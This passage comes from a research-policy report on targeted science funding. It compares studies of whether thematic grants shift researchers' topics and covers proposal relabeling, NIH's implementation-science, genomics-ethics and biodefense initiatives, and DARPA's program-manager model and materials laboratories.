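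Under either reading, the grant did little to change what its recipients studied. But rejected applicants may have found other grants, so the comparison is between winning this grant and having whatever other funding, if any, the rejected applicants found.

### Why the results differ

In American energy research, a targeted program seems to have had a larger effect on what scientists study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who received grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with matched controls. After funding, the grant holders' research moved closer to the topic of the grant than the controls' research did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a part of the Energy Department that explicitly tries to bring new scientists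 into clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

| Study | Grant holders compared with | Topic measured by | How long followed | Extra movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Nielsen | Similar researchers with open grants | Citation clusters | Papers up to 2017 | Small, then mostly gone |
| RoRI | Researchers with open grants | Citation clusters | Before, during and after the grant | None clear |
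| Mancuso and Broström | Rejected applicants | Wording of papers and call | Five years after the call | None |
| Popp and colleagues | Matched controls | Wording of papers and grants | After funding, with no number of years given | Yes, most for ARPA-E |
| Myers | Rejected applicants | Medical subject headings | At least five years | Yes, gone after about five years |

Different comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. Madsen and Nielsen, like RoRI, compared targeted grants with open ones, so they measured what naming the topic added to having a grant. Popp and colleagues compared grant holders with matched controls, which combines the effects of applying, winning and already moving toward the topic. The closest Swedish equivalent, which compared applicants with non-applicants, also showed movement toward the topic, so the Swedish and American results agree on this point. They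 would conflict only if Popp and colleagues had found that winners moved further than losers, a comparison they did not make.

Because the energy study measured every program in the same way, the contrast between ARPA-E and general calls is the more useful part of it. Some of that contrast arises because applicants to general calls choose their own topics, usually close to their existing work, and so have little distance left to move. ARPA-E's staff may also be good at finding scientists who were already about to enter clean energy. Even so, grant holders moved most under ARPA-E, the program most strongly intended to recruit newcomers.

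Most of the other programs had weaker intentions. RoRI found that funders use *targeted* to describe programs with very different goals and designs. *Societal targeting in researcher funding* distinguishes four things a funder may be asking for: work across disciplines, work with people outside academia, research on a chosen problem, and results that users can apply. A program meant mainly to get researchers talking to hospitals could succeed without changing the topic of any paper. RoRI's analysis covered only publications, so it would have missed that success, along with any patents or contracts.

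The studies also measured different kinds of movement between topics. Madsen and Nielsen measured how far people moved from their own earlier work, in any direction, while the Swedish and energy studies measured whether people came closer to a stated topic. A physicist who used a thematic grant to start something new but unrelated to the theme would raise the first measure and not the second. Madsen found nearly the same gaps, about 0.08 during the grant and 0.01 after it, when the analysis was repeated with 3,972 topics instead of 868, although a map of 868 topics covering all of science may miss a switch from one virus to another. Measures based on words are more vulnerable to relabeling than citation clusters.

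The energy result is weakest on length of follow-up, which matters most for judging whether a field will last. Popp and colleagues report greater similarity "after funding" without giving a number of years, so their result is good evidence that ARPA-E attracted people to clean energy but no evidence yet that they stayed. The NIH calls might also have seemed a lasting success if Myers had stopped looking after three years.

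### Relabeling

Sociologists, notably Grit Laudel and Jochen Gläser, have looked for relabeling by asking scientists how they write proposals. In the interviews that Madsen reviews, researchers told Laudel and Gläser they paid attention to funders' priorities, tailored proposals to fit, and sometimes took up a topic because a program had set it. Laudel also found that broad themes make tailoring easier, because more existing projects fit under them. Luukkonen and Thomas (2016) describe a middle course, in which scientists connect their own interests to the sponsor's. The NIH proposals that Myers scored also looked like this.

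Interviews can show that scientists tailor or relabel their research to fit a grant, and how they do it, but they are a poor way to find out how common this is. It is also hard for outsiders to distinguish tailoring from relabeling. For example, a chemist studying crystal surfaces might add a battery experiment, which is some energy research, or only a paragraph about batteries, which is not, and the two proposals might read almost the same.

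The follow-up studies suggest that targeted grants led to some new work, not only relabeling of existing work. British thematic grants produced papers in different citation clusters from the holders' earlier work to a greater extent than open grants did, which a change of vocabulary alone would not explain. RoRI also found that papers from targeted grants had a distinctive focus. However, the difference between targeted and open grants was small, and the data cannot show how many grants led to a lot of new work and how many led to none.

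*Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) compares what projects promised with what they published, for the European Union's health programs and several kinds of NIH grant. The EU funds collaborative health research through targeted calls in seven-year programs, and it has wanted less laboratory work and more research that reaches patients. The NIH grants in the comparison mostly support projects that scientists design themselves, as do grants from the European Research Council, an EU funder that sets no topics.

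Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues sorted 26,510 project descriptions into five levels of research: basic biomedical work, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in populations, and health management and policy. Experts classified a sample by hand, and software trained on that sample classified the rest. In a random check, the software's classifications matched the experts' 82% of the time.

The EU descriptions changed a great deal. In the 2007–2013 program, projects were spread fairly evenly over the levels, apart from a small share on population risk. In its successor, Horizon 2020, more than a third were about health management and policy, another 30% were about diagnosis and screening, and less than 5% were basic research. Grants without set topics changed little. More than 80% of European Research Council projects in the life sciences were basic research in both periods, and the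 share in one large NIH grant type fell from 72% to 67%.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues then applied the same five levels to the papers that came out of the projects. Although the applicants had described their projects in the way the calls asked, the papers had changed only moderately, and basic biomedical research remained a central part of them, even in the EU's targeted programs.

Relabeling would produce this gap, but so would other things. EU health projects have many partners, so a project mainly about hospital management may include a laboratory that writes most of its papers. Work on management and policy may also appear in guidelines or official reports, which a search of journals would miss. The software had to assign each project a single level, so a proposal with a long section on policy and a short one on cells would count only as policy research. The error rate of about one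 in five is less of a concern, since random errors tend to hide a change like this one. The gap is best read as an upper limit on how much applicants relabeled.

The comparison also follows programs rather than people. Some of the change in the descriptions came from the EU picking different applicants in Horizon 2020, so the data can't show whether any one group learned to write differently. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason to be cautious about the text of winning proposals. That text is the easiest evidence for a funder to collect, but in this case it made the EU's influence look larger than it was.

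### What a detour is worth, and the case for insiders

A temporary change of topic is still useful if it gives the funder the vaccine or dataset it wanted. It may also change the researchers, though the evidence is mixed. Carayol and Lanoë (2017), cited by Mancuso and Broström, studied a French agency that ran both thematic and open calls. Researchers with thematic grants widened their circle of co-authors more than comparable researchers with open grants, but their papers had less citation impact. The new collaborations could outlast the grant and make it easier to return to the topic later.

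Madsen and Nielsen found no sign that thematic grants led researchers to combine distant topics. They used an index that rises when a researcher works on more topics, divides the effort more evenly among them, and chooses topics that rarely cite each other. Both groups scored slightly higher after their grants, by nearly the same amount. Papers written after a thematic grant somewhat resembled the grant's papers, with a similarity score of 0.60, so researchers did not drop the topic entirely. Some of that resemblance must come from topics they had been studying all along.

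When researchers move into a subject only temporarily, each new cohort has to learn it and then takes the knowledge away, so a funder trying to build a field pays for the same learning again. The Sloan Foundation, which funded Popp's project, raised another concern, that established researchers who change direction to speed up work on one subject also slow down work on the subjects they leave.

In a 2019 review, Gläser argued that the most effective way to promote research on a topic is to fund people who already work on it. According to Madsen's dissertation, he also suggested in that review that a funder's strongest tool may be its refusal to fund certain topics. Scientists have more ways to resist moving to a new topic than to continue their research without funding.

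Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, gives some support to the first idea. Alnor scored the teams behind nearly a million biomedical papers by how much earlier work their members had done on each paper's topic. Teams one standard deviation above the average in experience were more than twice as likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations as teams one standard deviation below it, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The link held among papers that the same team published in the same year, which makes it harder to attribute to some teams being better. Alnor concluded that temporary shifts caused by targeted funding could lead to less influential research. Papers get more citations when their subjects already have many readers, though, so citation counts may undervalue early work on a topic that nobody has much experience with.

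Defenders of targeted calls sometimes accept that researchers already close to the topic will win most of the money. *How project funding contributes to science society communication*, an article in the Norwegian policy magazine *Forskningspolitikk*, describes thematic calls as society's way of talking to science, which lets researchers who already care about a problem adjust their work to it. A call that does only this doesn't require anyone to change fields. That would fit the data from Britain, Norway and Switzerland, where the people who won targeted grants were already working on related topics.

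But insiders who get targeted grants may have been able to get the money elsewhere. If an insider would have won an open grant for the same work, the targeted grant frees the open money for somebody else, and the topic gains nothing. Funding insiders makes most sense when a topic has a few committed researchers who keep losing in the open competition because no panel knows their subject, and it makes no sense when a topic has no insiders yet.

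ARPA-E is the main evidence against Gläser. Its grant holders did move, so a funder can recruit newcomers if it sets out to, at least for a while. How the two approaches compare depends on how much the newcomers cost and how many stayed, and the number who stayed is still unknown.

A funder might also do better by choosing people who are already likely to change topics. *Off the beaten path* found no relation between research funding and whether scientists entered new fields, but each step up the academic ladder made them more likely to do so. Earlier work that Madsen cites also found that changes of topic cluster around career moves such as starting a postdoctoral position or getting tenure. A call open only to people in their first years as professors might therefore reach more scientists willing to change fields, though it would have to overcome the caution of those whose tenure depends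 on steady output.

Insiders stay on the topic anyway, but a field lasts only if their students and junior colleagues also take it to new posts. The five follow-up studies can't show whether that happens, because they track only the grant holders. Mancuso and Broström suggest studying the junior co-applicants on each proposal next. A co-applicant who was 28 when the foundation published its first call in this set would now be in their forties, with a publication record long enough to check.

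## NIH initiatives that acquired review panels, training and repeat funding

Most of the follow-up studies tracked people through a single grant. NIH has sometimes repeated its calls on a topic for decades and built review panels and training programs around them. Two such initiatives, one on how proven treatments reach ordinary clinics and the other on the ethics of genomics, still fund research more than twenty years after their first calls. A third, the rush into biodefense after the anthrax attacks of 2001, brought in far more money much faster and provoked a public protest from microbiologists.

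### Four steps from a call to a field

A call is more likely to grow into a field if each step supplies what the next one needs:

1. *The call produces applications.* Scientists learn that a funder wants work on the topic, and some of them write proposals.
2. *A standing panel produces reviewers who understand the topic.* The panel for an RFA usually meets once. A standing panel meets every review cycle, so its members learn how to judge the topic and applicants learn what the members expect.
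3. *Training produces people whose first specialty is the topic.* They have no earlier subject to drift back to when a grant ends.
4. *Repeat calls let people plan careers.* A rejected applicant can revise and try again, and a doctoral student can expect to find a competition to enter after graduating.

Ginexi, in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, draws on 22 years as an NIH program officer to explain the value of specialist review. When NIH convened a panel for a targeted call, proposals on a rare disease competed with one another rather than with proposals on cancer immunotherapy and heart genetics, as they would have in a general panel. Sampat recounts that a 1976 congressional investigation found "a strong bias for basic scientific inquiry" in NIH peer review, which put applied topics at a further disadvantage.

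Specialists may also favor their own kind of work. Sampat describes a 2018 study by Li that found applicants do better when reviewers work on subjects close to theirs. Li concluded that the reviewers' better information made up for their bias. This is reassuring about how specialists choose among proposals within a field, but it is little evidence of whether a new field's panel will welcome outsiders.

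### Implementation research

Implementation research studies how to get proven treatments into routine use. Chambers (2026), in *Advancing Implementation Science in Health*, gives a hypothetical example in which half of clinics adopt a treatment, half of their staff learn it, half of those staff use it, and half of the eligible patients receive it. Only about 6% of patients would then benefit.

Chambers, who became the program officer for this topic at the National Institute of Mental Health, recalls that in 2001 researchers used inconsistent terms, had few places to present or publish, and wrote more commentaries than studies. The institute issued its first program announcement on the topic in 2002 and held workshops for possible applicants. It also issued RFAs for projects that paired researchers with state mental health agencies.

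In 2005, the mental health and cancer institutes and several others issued a set of NIH-wide program announcements. A temporary panel reviewed the applications, and NIH trained both applicants and reviewers. The first annual conference followed in 2007, a standing review panel in 2010 and a summer training institute in 2011. By 2012, the conference had more than 1,200 registrants. The standing panel still operates. It took the name Science of Implementation in Health and Healthcare in 2020, according to *Community and partner engagement in dissemination and implementation research* (Villalobos, Blachman-Demner and colleagues, 2023). NIH has kept reissuing the announcements, and the current version, *Dissemination and Implementation Research in Health*, lists 19 institutes and centers and runs until January 2028.

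These were mostly program announcements, not targeted solicitations in the strict sense. NIH offered applicants reviewers who knew the field and a predictable application date, but proposals still competed for money from the institutes' ordinary budgets. Joining therefore required little of an institute, and the list of participants overstates how committed they were. Tinkle, Kimball and colleagues (2013), in *Dissemination and Implementation Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health*, counted 76 grants under the calls between 2005 and 2012, worth $79.2 million. The cancer and mental health institutes, which had started the effort, provided 61% of that money.

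Grant numbers grew slowly at first. *Implementation science in cancer prevention and control* (Neta, Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) identified 67 relevant grants at the National Cancer Institute from the first decade. The institute made 4 such awards in 2003 and 15 in 2012, according to *Navigating the field of implementation science towards maturity* (Chambers and Emmons, 2024). Across NIH, *A review of policy dissemination and implementation research* (Purtle, Peters and Brownson, 2016) found 146 projects funded through the calls between 2007 and 2014. *Portfolio analysis of NCI-funded implementation science grants studying sustainability of cancer control* (Correa-Mendez, Chambers and Neta, 2026) worked from 351 implementation grants at the cancer institute for 2017 to 2023. The searches differed, so the jump from 67 to 351 overstates the growth, but the number of grants clearly rose.

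The training institute has the best evaluation of any part of the initiative. In its first five years, it drew 1,100 applicants and taught 197 of them for a week each. Vinson, Clyne and colleagues (2019), in *Building capacity*, compared those trainees with 125 applicants who had scored nearly as well but missed out. They searched NIH's internal records for both groups' later grant applications and kept those that involved implementation research:

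| Outcome | Trainees | Unselected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications funded, all types | 25% | 19% |
| Larger grants funded | 23% | 15% |
| Smaller grants funded | 24% | 26% |
| Presented at the field's annual conference | 30% | 18% |

The advantage was confined to larger grants, which fits a course that taught people to write proposals for standard five-year projects. Some of the gap may also reflect promise that the selection committee spotted and the scores missed. Vinson works at the National Cancer Institute, which sponsored the training. Even so, the result is useful because the people in the comparison group also wanted to enter the field.

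In a survey, 19% of the trainees who replied had gone on to review for NIH as experts in implementation research, compared with 3.6% of the unselected applicants who replied. Only half of the trainees and 22% of the unselected applicants responded, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. If the gap is real, the training supplied the panel with new members, who then judged how well proposals used the methods they had been taught.

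Critics within the field worry about that loop. Chambers and Emmons describe how Beidas and colleagues imagined that the field had failed and asked why. One answer was that implementation researchers, in trying to make their subject look coherent, had kept out investigators with limited training. Another was that they had multiplied theoretical frameworks to gain legitimacy and had favored treatments that are easy to introduce. A specialist panel protects a young topic from reviewers who dislike it, but it can also reward proposals for using its vocabulary, which encourages another form of relabeling.

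In 2016, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used a one-time RFA to train people in implementation research. It paid ten institutions $2.84 million each in direct costs, and the institutions supported 75 scholars. Khan, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Growing implementation scientists*, report that 36% of the scholars' later grant applications succeeded, excluding student loan repayment awards. Scholars who won a research project grant took a median of 43 months to do so, compared with 60 months in an NIH-wide group of early-career awardees. The 43-month figure leaves out anyone who had not yet won by September 2025, which makes the scholars look faster than they are. Khan and colleagues had no control group and counted grants on any topic, so their figures show that the scholars did well in research but not that they stayed in implementation research.

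The institute's later funding is better evidence about the field. It never repeated the RFA, relying instead on general announcements. Between 2013 and 2023, it received 236 applications for career awards focused on implementation research and funded 123 of them. The topic could evidently win training money at this institute without reserved funds. NIH now expects the same elsewhere, and its highlighted topic *Training and Career Development in Dissemination and Implementation Science* (2026) directs applicants to the agency's general calls.

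The field's main weakness is its reliance on the US government. Other funders include the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which Congress created to compare treatments. Canada, Britain and Australia also built implementation research into their national programs. American universities have put little of their own money into the field. *Implementation science infrastructure in U.S. academic institutions* (Mejia, Oakes and colleagues, 2026) identified 48 university centers and surveyed their leaders. Of the 12 who gave full funding information, 10 relied on grants and 6 had institutional support. That group is small and self-selected, but *Mapping the landscape of dissemination and implementation science across the CTSA consortium* (Li, Duffort and colleagues, 2026) found similarly limited support at the 66 clinical research hubs that NIH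 funds. Judging by the hubs' websites, only 45% had a formal unit for the subject and 12% offered training grants in it.

In early 2025, NIH began to cancel grants it had already awarded, giving reasons such as a change in agency priorities. Beidas and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation science grant terminations in the United States*, reviewed 702 canceled grants and classed 52 as implementation research. Those grants were worth $165 million, of which NIH had yet to pay about $86 million. Twelve were for training or career development and supported about 50 people. Many NIH institutes had funded implementation science, but all of them were under the same administration. Beidas and colleagues, who edit the field's main journals, called for more varied funding, including from foundations, companies and health systems.

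### The genomics ethics program

In October 1988, James Watson, who led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, said at a press conference that some of the project's money would pay for studies of its effects on society. Genetic information could expose people to discrimination by employers and insurers, and the history of eugenics gave the planners reason to worry. In March 1989, NIH published its first call for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the work.

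NIH's program on ethical, legal and social implications research received a set share of the NIH genome center's budget from the start. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), that share began at 3% and rose to 5% in 1991. Congress wrote the 5% minimum into law in 1993. Because its funding was a percentage of the center's budget, the program grew with the center, from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) notes that the program made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics.

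The program began issuing repeat calls early and has continued to do so. ELSIhub (2024), the program's resource center, reports that program announcements with their own review criteria or due dates have been the main route for researchers' proposals since 1991. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2026), which succeeded the genome center, has proposed renewing the current announcements with only minor changes. Larger projects could last up to five years and exploratory ones up to three.

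Training and institutions came later. The institute and two partners set up the first four research centers in 2004. By 2020, the program was funding three university training programs and spending about 18% of its budget on training of all kinds. When the centers' funding came up for renewal that year, only existing centers could apply, which protected them from new competitors. UNC School of Medicine (2026) announced the field's seventh congress for June 2026 in Chapel Hill, by which time the field's community had existed for more than three decades.

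An advisory group reported in 2000 that the portfolio contained very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses, and suggested that the format of NIH's main research grant might not suit those disciplines. In this case, money and repeat calls were not enough to attract the range of researchers that the topic needed.

The most persistent criticism is that the field depends on the institution it studies. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that housing the program inside the genome project ruled out independent critique. Kitcher also thought that the program spent too much effort on later social effects and too little on steering the research itself. Some bioethicists feared that grants would leave their colleagues professionally indebted to the project. Watson strengthened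 their case when he said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked," as quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

A dispute in 1996 showed that the program's working group had limited independence. Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, accusing the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said that it needed "some limits to its autonomy." An outside review then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body, the remaining members resigned, and later advisory groups had the narrower job of reviewing grants and suggesting priorities. The grants program continued, with funding guaranteed by a law that gave the working group no comparable protection.

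Dolan and colleagues reply to the charge of dependence by pointing out that the program is a competition open to all US scholars and that most of its money goes to projects researchers propose themselves (71% in 2023, according to ELSIhub). They also argue that almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology existed before the program, and they credit its research with helping bring about the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and the Supreme Court's decision against patents on natural genes.

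That record shows the researchers affected policy, but it answers only part of the criticism. The discrimination law restrained insurers and employers, and the patent ruling restrained companies, but neither put much pressure on the institute that paid for the research. Kitcher's charge would be easier to judge from how often the program has funded work critical of genome science, and Dolan and colleagues concede that a review might find gaps there. Dolan works at a center the institute funds. Program staff have since analyzed more than 600 awards over 35 years by topic, population and approach, according to NHGRI's *GSWG Council Update* (2026). That analysis covers only funded projects, so it cannot show which critical proposals panels rejected or scholars never wrote.

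The field also depends on the institute for money. The Department of Energy, the genome project's other American sponsor, eventually closed its smaller ethics program. The institute gives its own program a percentage of its research budget, so the program's funding falls when that budget does. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026) lists $663.2 million for the institute in 2026 and a request of $620 million for 2027, which would be a cut of about 6.5%.

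The European Commission began to fund similar work in 1994 under the label ELSA, then later switched to "responsible research and innovation." European researchers who wanted to stay funded had to adopt the new label, which is why Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij titled their paper *Adapt or perish?*

### The biodefense surge

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Congress responded by funding research on germs that could be used as weapons, and NIH's yearly biodefense spending rose from roughly $50 million to about $1.5 billion in two years. Most of the money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which issued targeted calls for proposals, paid for high-security laboratories and created a network of regional research centers that also trained young scientists.

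Researchers took up the money quickly. In March 2005, more than 700 microbiologists, led by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, published an open letter in *Science* to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. They had compared the institute's grants before and after 2001 and found that those on six bacterial diseases with potential as weapons, including anthrax and plague, had risen about fifteenfold from a few dozen. Grants on harmless model microbes had fallen by about 40%, and those on other disease-causing microbes by more than a quarter. They argued that NIH was diverting money and people from the basic research at the core of their field to germs that make few people ill.

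Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, replied that Congress had added the biodefense money to the budget. They argued that the money would not have gone to ordinary microbiology without the terrorist threat.

Both sides could be right, because the letter was about scientists' effort as well as money. A laboratory that studies *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless soil bacterium, already knows much of what it needs to study the related anthrax bacterium. Myers found scientists willing to make small changes of topic like this, and in this case the funding on offer was enormous. If many such laboratories switched, core microbiology would have lost researchers even though Congress had not taken money from it. The decline may also have happened because NIH's total budget stopped growing quickly after 2003, which made every kind of grant harder to win. Comparing the number of applications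 on ordinary microbes, as well as awards, would help separate the two explanations.

The surge was most effective at attracting applications, since thousands of microbiologists already worked in related fields. It offered less career security because its budget depended on how seriously Congress took the threat. The regional centers lasted about a decade. The letter reported the number of grants rather than researchers, so it can't show how many newcomers kept working on anthrax or plague.

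### How the three initiatives score

| Test | Implementation research | Genomics ethics | Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers stay after their grant | Likely, but nobody followed the first grant holders | Likely, with the same gap | Unknown |
| New people enter without the founding money | Yes, including through general calls and programs abroad | Some, though the founder pays for much of the training | Unknown |
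| The field has its own institutions | Yes: a standing panel, a conference, journals and courses | Yes: a congress, research centers and training programs | Partly: laboratories and centers, some of them temporary |
| More than one source pays | Partly: several US agencies and some foreign funders | Weak in the US, where one institute dominates | Weak: mostly branches of the US government |

Except for the study of the training institute, the evidence behind these scores is program histories and grant counts, mostly written by people who ran the programs or received their money. Chambers, for example, issued many of the calls that Chambers and Emmons describe. The histories are reliable on dates and sums, but they include no comparison with a similar topic that lacked a panel or repeat calls.

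Implementation research might have grown without the NIH initiative. Evidence-based medicine was spreading in the 1990s, and Chambers and Emmons note that the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had their own programs for moving research into practice. The case that the ethics program created its field is stronger, because little earlier work existed and the money came before most of the researchers. But the genome project was bound to attract lawyers and philosophers, so some of that work would also have appeared without the 5% set-aside.

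Neither field has yet had to continue without NIH support. Their review criteria, courses and conferences developed while NIH was issuing calls, and no one knows how many would survive if the calls stopped. Researchers whose grants NIH canceled in 2025 are an early case to watch, especially the 50 or so trainees, who had the least time to find other support.

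## DARPA programs: program managers, fixed terms and what remained afterward

DARPA's programs have a planned end, and the manager who designed each one usually leaves within about five years, so the researchers they fund have to find other support much sooner than those in NIH's long-running initiatives. Some of the communities DARPA gathered grew into established fields, while others shrank or merged back into existing ones.

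### How a manager gathers a community

The best accounts of what managers do come from interviews. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds interviewed 22 professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 12 current or former agency officials for a chapter of Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019). Fuchs drew on more than fifty interviews about four semiconductor technologies that DARPA funded between 1992 and 2008 for *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*.

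A new manager usually arrives with a specific technical idea. The manager often spends a year or more reading about it, visiting laboratories and holding small meetings, then divides the problem into parts and writes a call for proposals on them. Expert reviewers comment on the proposals, but the manager picks the reviewers and has most of the say over which teams win. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, managers traditionally needed to convince only their office director and the head of the agency to fund a project.

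The call can bring together people who would not otherwise apply for the same money. In August 2016, David Gunning briefed potential bidders on a program for AI systems that can explain their decisions to users. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list two areas in which teams could bid. One was for machine-learning researchers to build systems that explain themselves, and the other was for work on the psychology of explanation. A standing panel in either discipline would have had little reason to put both in one competition.

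Managers also look for work that is already under way. In the 1990s, Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles showed a manager a chart, with only two data points, of how adding germanium to silicon changes its electrical properties. The manager told Woo that "two dots don't make a program," and Woo faxed a third the next day. The manager sent Woo a small sum, then phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave Meyerson about $2 million. A third researcher, Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the company Amberwave, had already shown the manager that the material was feasible. Fuchs points out that leading scientists tend to guard their early results, so the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing.

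DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops, including Fitzgerald and Meyerson, who had never published or patented together. In sociology, a broker is someone who links otherwise unconnected people. Fuchs argues that DARPA managers do more than brokers because they also choose the direction of the research. They may fund several people on one theme before introducing them, or have rivals compete, as one manager did by paying IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop different versions of a chip technology.

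A program manager who is about to leave needs another funder for the next stage. One manager told Fuchs that DARPA's money had been "the validation for IBM to spend their own." A professor described a similar sequence in universities. DARPA pays first, the researcher publishes a paper or two, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) then funds the work "in a second wave." The managers of the 1990s insisted that DARPA should not be the one to sustain a technology.

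Managers often set targets higher than anyone expects to reach, so that missing one starts a discussion about whether the goal was right. They would often rather redefine a project than kill it. But DARPA does cut teams off, sometimes because a competing approach has won or the agency's budget has shrunk. A professor can then lose a doctoral student's funding halfway through the thesis. Several of the MIT professors told Piore and colleagues that their experience with DARPA had led them to spread their funding across agencies. They still found DARPA work exciting, and considered NSF grants dull but safe.

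The kind of community managers build depends on whom they are allowed to fund. Under Tony Tether, who directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, the share of its funding that went to universities fell by nearly half. Many calls required universities and start-ups to join teams led by established companies, and teams typically faced a review every six to nine months that could end their funding. Managers still held workshops, but competing chip companies now used them to coordinate their plans. Fuchs thinks this coordination may have been valuable in an industry where no firm could develop a new technology alone. It did less for university fields, which need students and professors who can stay with a topic.

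### Measuring the model

The claim that managers connect people has some statistical support. In *An organizational perspective to funding science*, Colatat (2015) examined the reports that MIT researchers file when they think they have invented something patentable. He matched DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other support, and found that the DARPA-funded ones were at least 6.0 percentage points more likely to involve people who had not collaborated before. This is good evidence that DARPA starts partnerships at MIT, but it doesn't show whether the partners kept working together after the program, and MIT professors are probably easier to connect than most.

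Piore and colleagues compared what came out of MIT's awards from 1997 to 2008. The average award in this table is their total funding divided by their number of awards:

| | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Average award | $2.1 million | $0.56 million |
| Awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Awards that supported a start-up | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Funding per patent | $7.1 million | $6.5 million |
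| Funding per start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

DARPA awards were about four times as likely as NSF awards to lead to a patent, but they were nearly four times as large. Per dollar, DARPA did slightly worse than NSF on patents and better on start-ups, though each agency had only 20 start-ups. The comparison does not adjust for DARPA choosing work that is closer to practical use.

Piore and colleagues wanted to study DARPA's projects more systematically, but the agency declined to provide the data, arguing that its work should be judged by its contribution to the armed forces. The fullest evaluation they knew of, a three-volume study from around 1990, covers about forty projects, including most of the famous ones. These were chosen largely because good records existed, and projects that DARPA abandoned were left out. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often DARPA programs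 work, though it does describe how the internet and stealth aircraft came about.

The managers may also get credit that belongs to the people they hired. Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* argues that many of the agency's best early projects came from exceptional contractors. If so, a funder that copies the manager's role without access to such contractors should expect weaker results.

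*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the DARPA model best suits research with a clear mission, on a technology still at an early stage, in a system where ideas move poorly between groups. The argument is mainly conceptual, but it agrees with the interviews. A program manager who introduces researchers to each other adds little in a field where everyone already meets at the same conferences.

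### The materials laboratories

One of DARPA's clearest successes at building a field owed little to modern-style program managers. In 1960, the agency, then called ARPA, signed contracts with Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and Northwestern to set up Interdisciplinary Laboratories, where physicists, chemists and metallurgists would study materials together. The first contracts ran for four years and were renewable, and the agency awarded nine more around the country, according to DARPA's *Materials Science*. The work statement required little more than research into why materials have the properties they do. ARPA spent $157.9 million on the laboratories between 1961 and 1970, according to France Science.

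In 1969, the peak year, the laboratories supported 600 professors and 2,385 graduate students and produced 360 doctorates, according to the National Academies' *The Overall Context of the Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program*. Douglas Osheroff was a graduate student in a group that Cornell's materials center supported when he and his supervisors discovered that a rare form of helium flows without friction at very low temperatures. They shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery.

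*From materials science to nanotechnology*, a history of Cornell's centers, holds that the new element was a peer group of university laboratories with funding steady enough to keep them stable. ARPA's support ended after about a decade. Congress had barred the military from funding research without a direct or apparent relationship to a military function, and in 1972 NSF took over the laboratories. NSF kept them as a separate program and gave each a block grant that the laboratory could divide among its projects.

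By the late 1980s, other funders were starting materials laboratories too. In *Data on U.S. Materials Research Laboratories*, Roy and Oevon surveyed 38 units in 1988 and identified the original funder of 35. State governments had started 11, NSF 9, universities 8 and ARPA 3. Elsewhere in the article, they put ARPA's share at a quarter, but on either figure most of the units had other founders. The units supported about 1,500 graduate students a year. A professional body, the Materials Research Society, had existed since 1973.

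University posts are harder to interpret because many of the new materials departments were probably old metallurgy departments with a new name. The number of American departments with "Materials" in their titles rose from 11 in 1964 to 51 in 1985, an increase of 40. Over the same years, metallurgy departments fell from 31 to 17 and minerals and mining departments from 9 to 5, and the total number of departments of all these kinds grew by only 21. However, a department that changes its name may also change whom it hires.

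Early evaluators found less effect than the laboratories' reputation suggests. A National Academy of Sciences study in 1974–75 found little or no relationship between the size of a university's block funding and its development as a "materials school." In 1978, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, compared universities that had NSF's materials laboratories with universities that won many ordinary materials grants. Experts reviewed 690 papers and found that the two groups' work did not differ significantly in how interdisciplinary or innovative it was. The laboratories did have better equipment and produced more than their share of the very best achievements.

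These comparisons would miss much of the benefit if the laboratories trained people who then worked elsewhere. For example, a Cornell graduate who became a professor at a university without a laboratory would improve the comparison group's results. Alan Heeger, a physicist who led Pennsylvania's laboratory and shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, later helped create a materials center at Santa Barbara, according to MRSEC's *A Collective Collaboration*. The evaluations are therefore better evidence about whether block grants lead to better papers than about whether the program spread a field.

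NSF continued its support, but between 1994 and 1996 it replaced its 10 large laboratories with 24 smaller centers that had to compete regularly for renewal. The National Academies estimated that, after a decade of rising university costs, the average center could do only about 40% as much as a laboratory could in 1993.

### Computing in the 1960s

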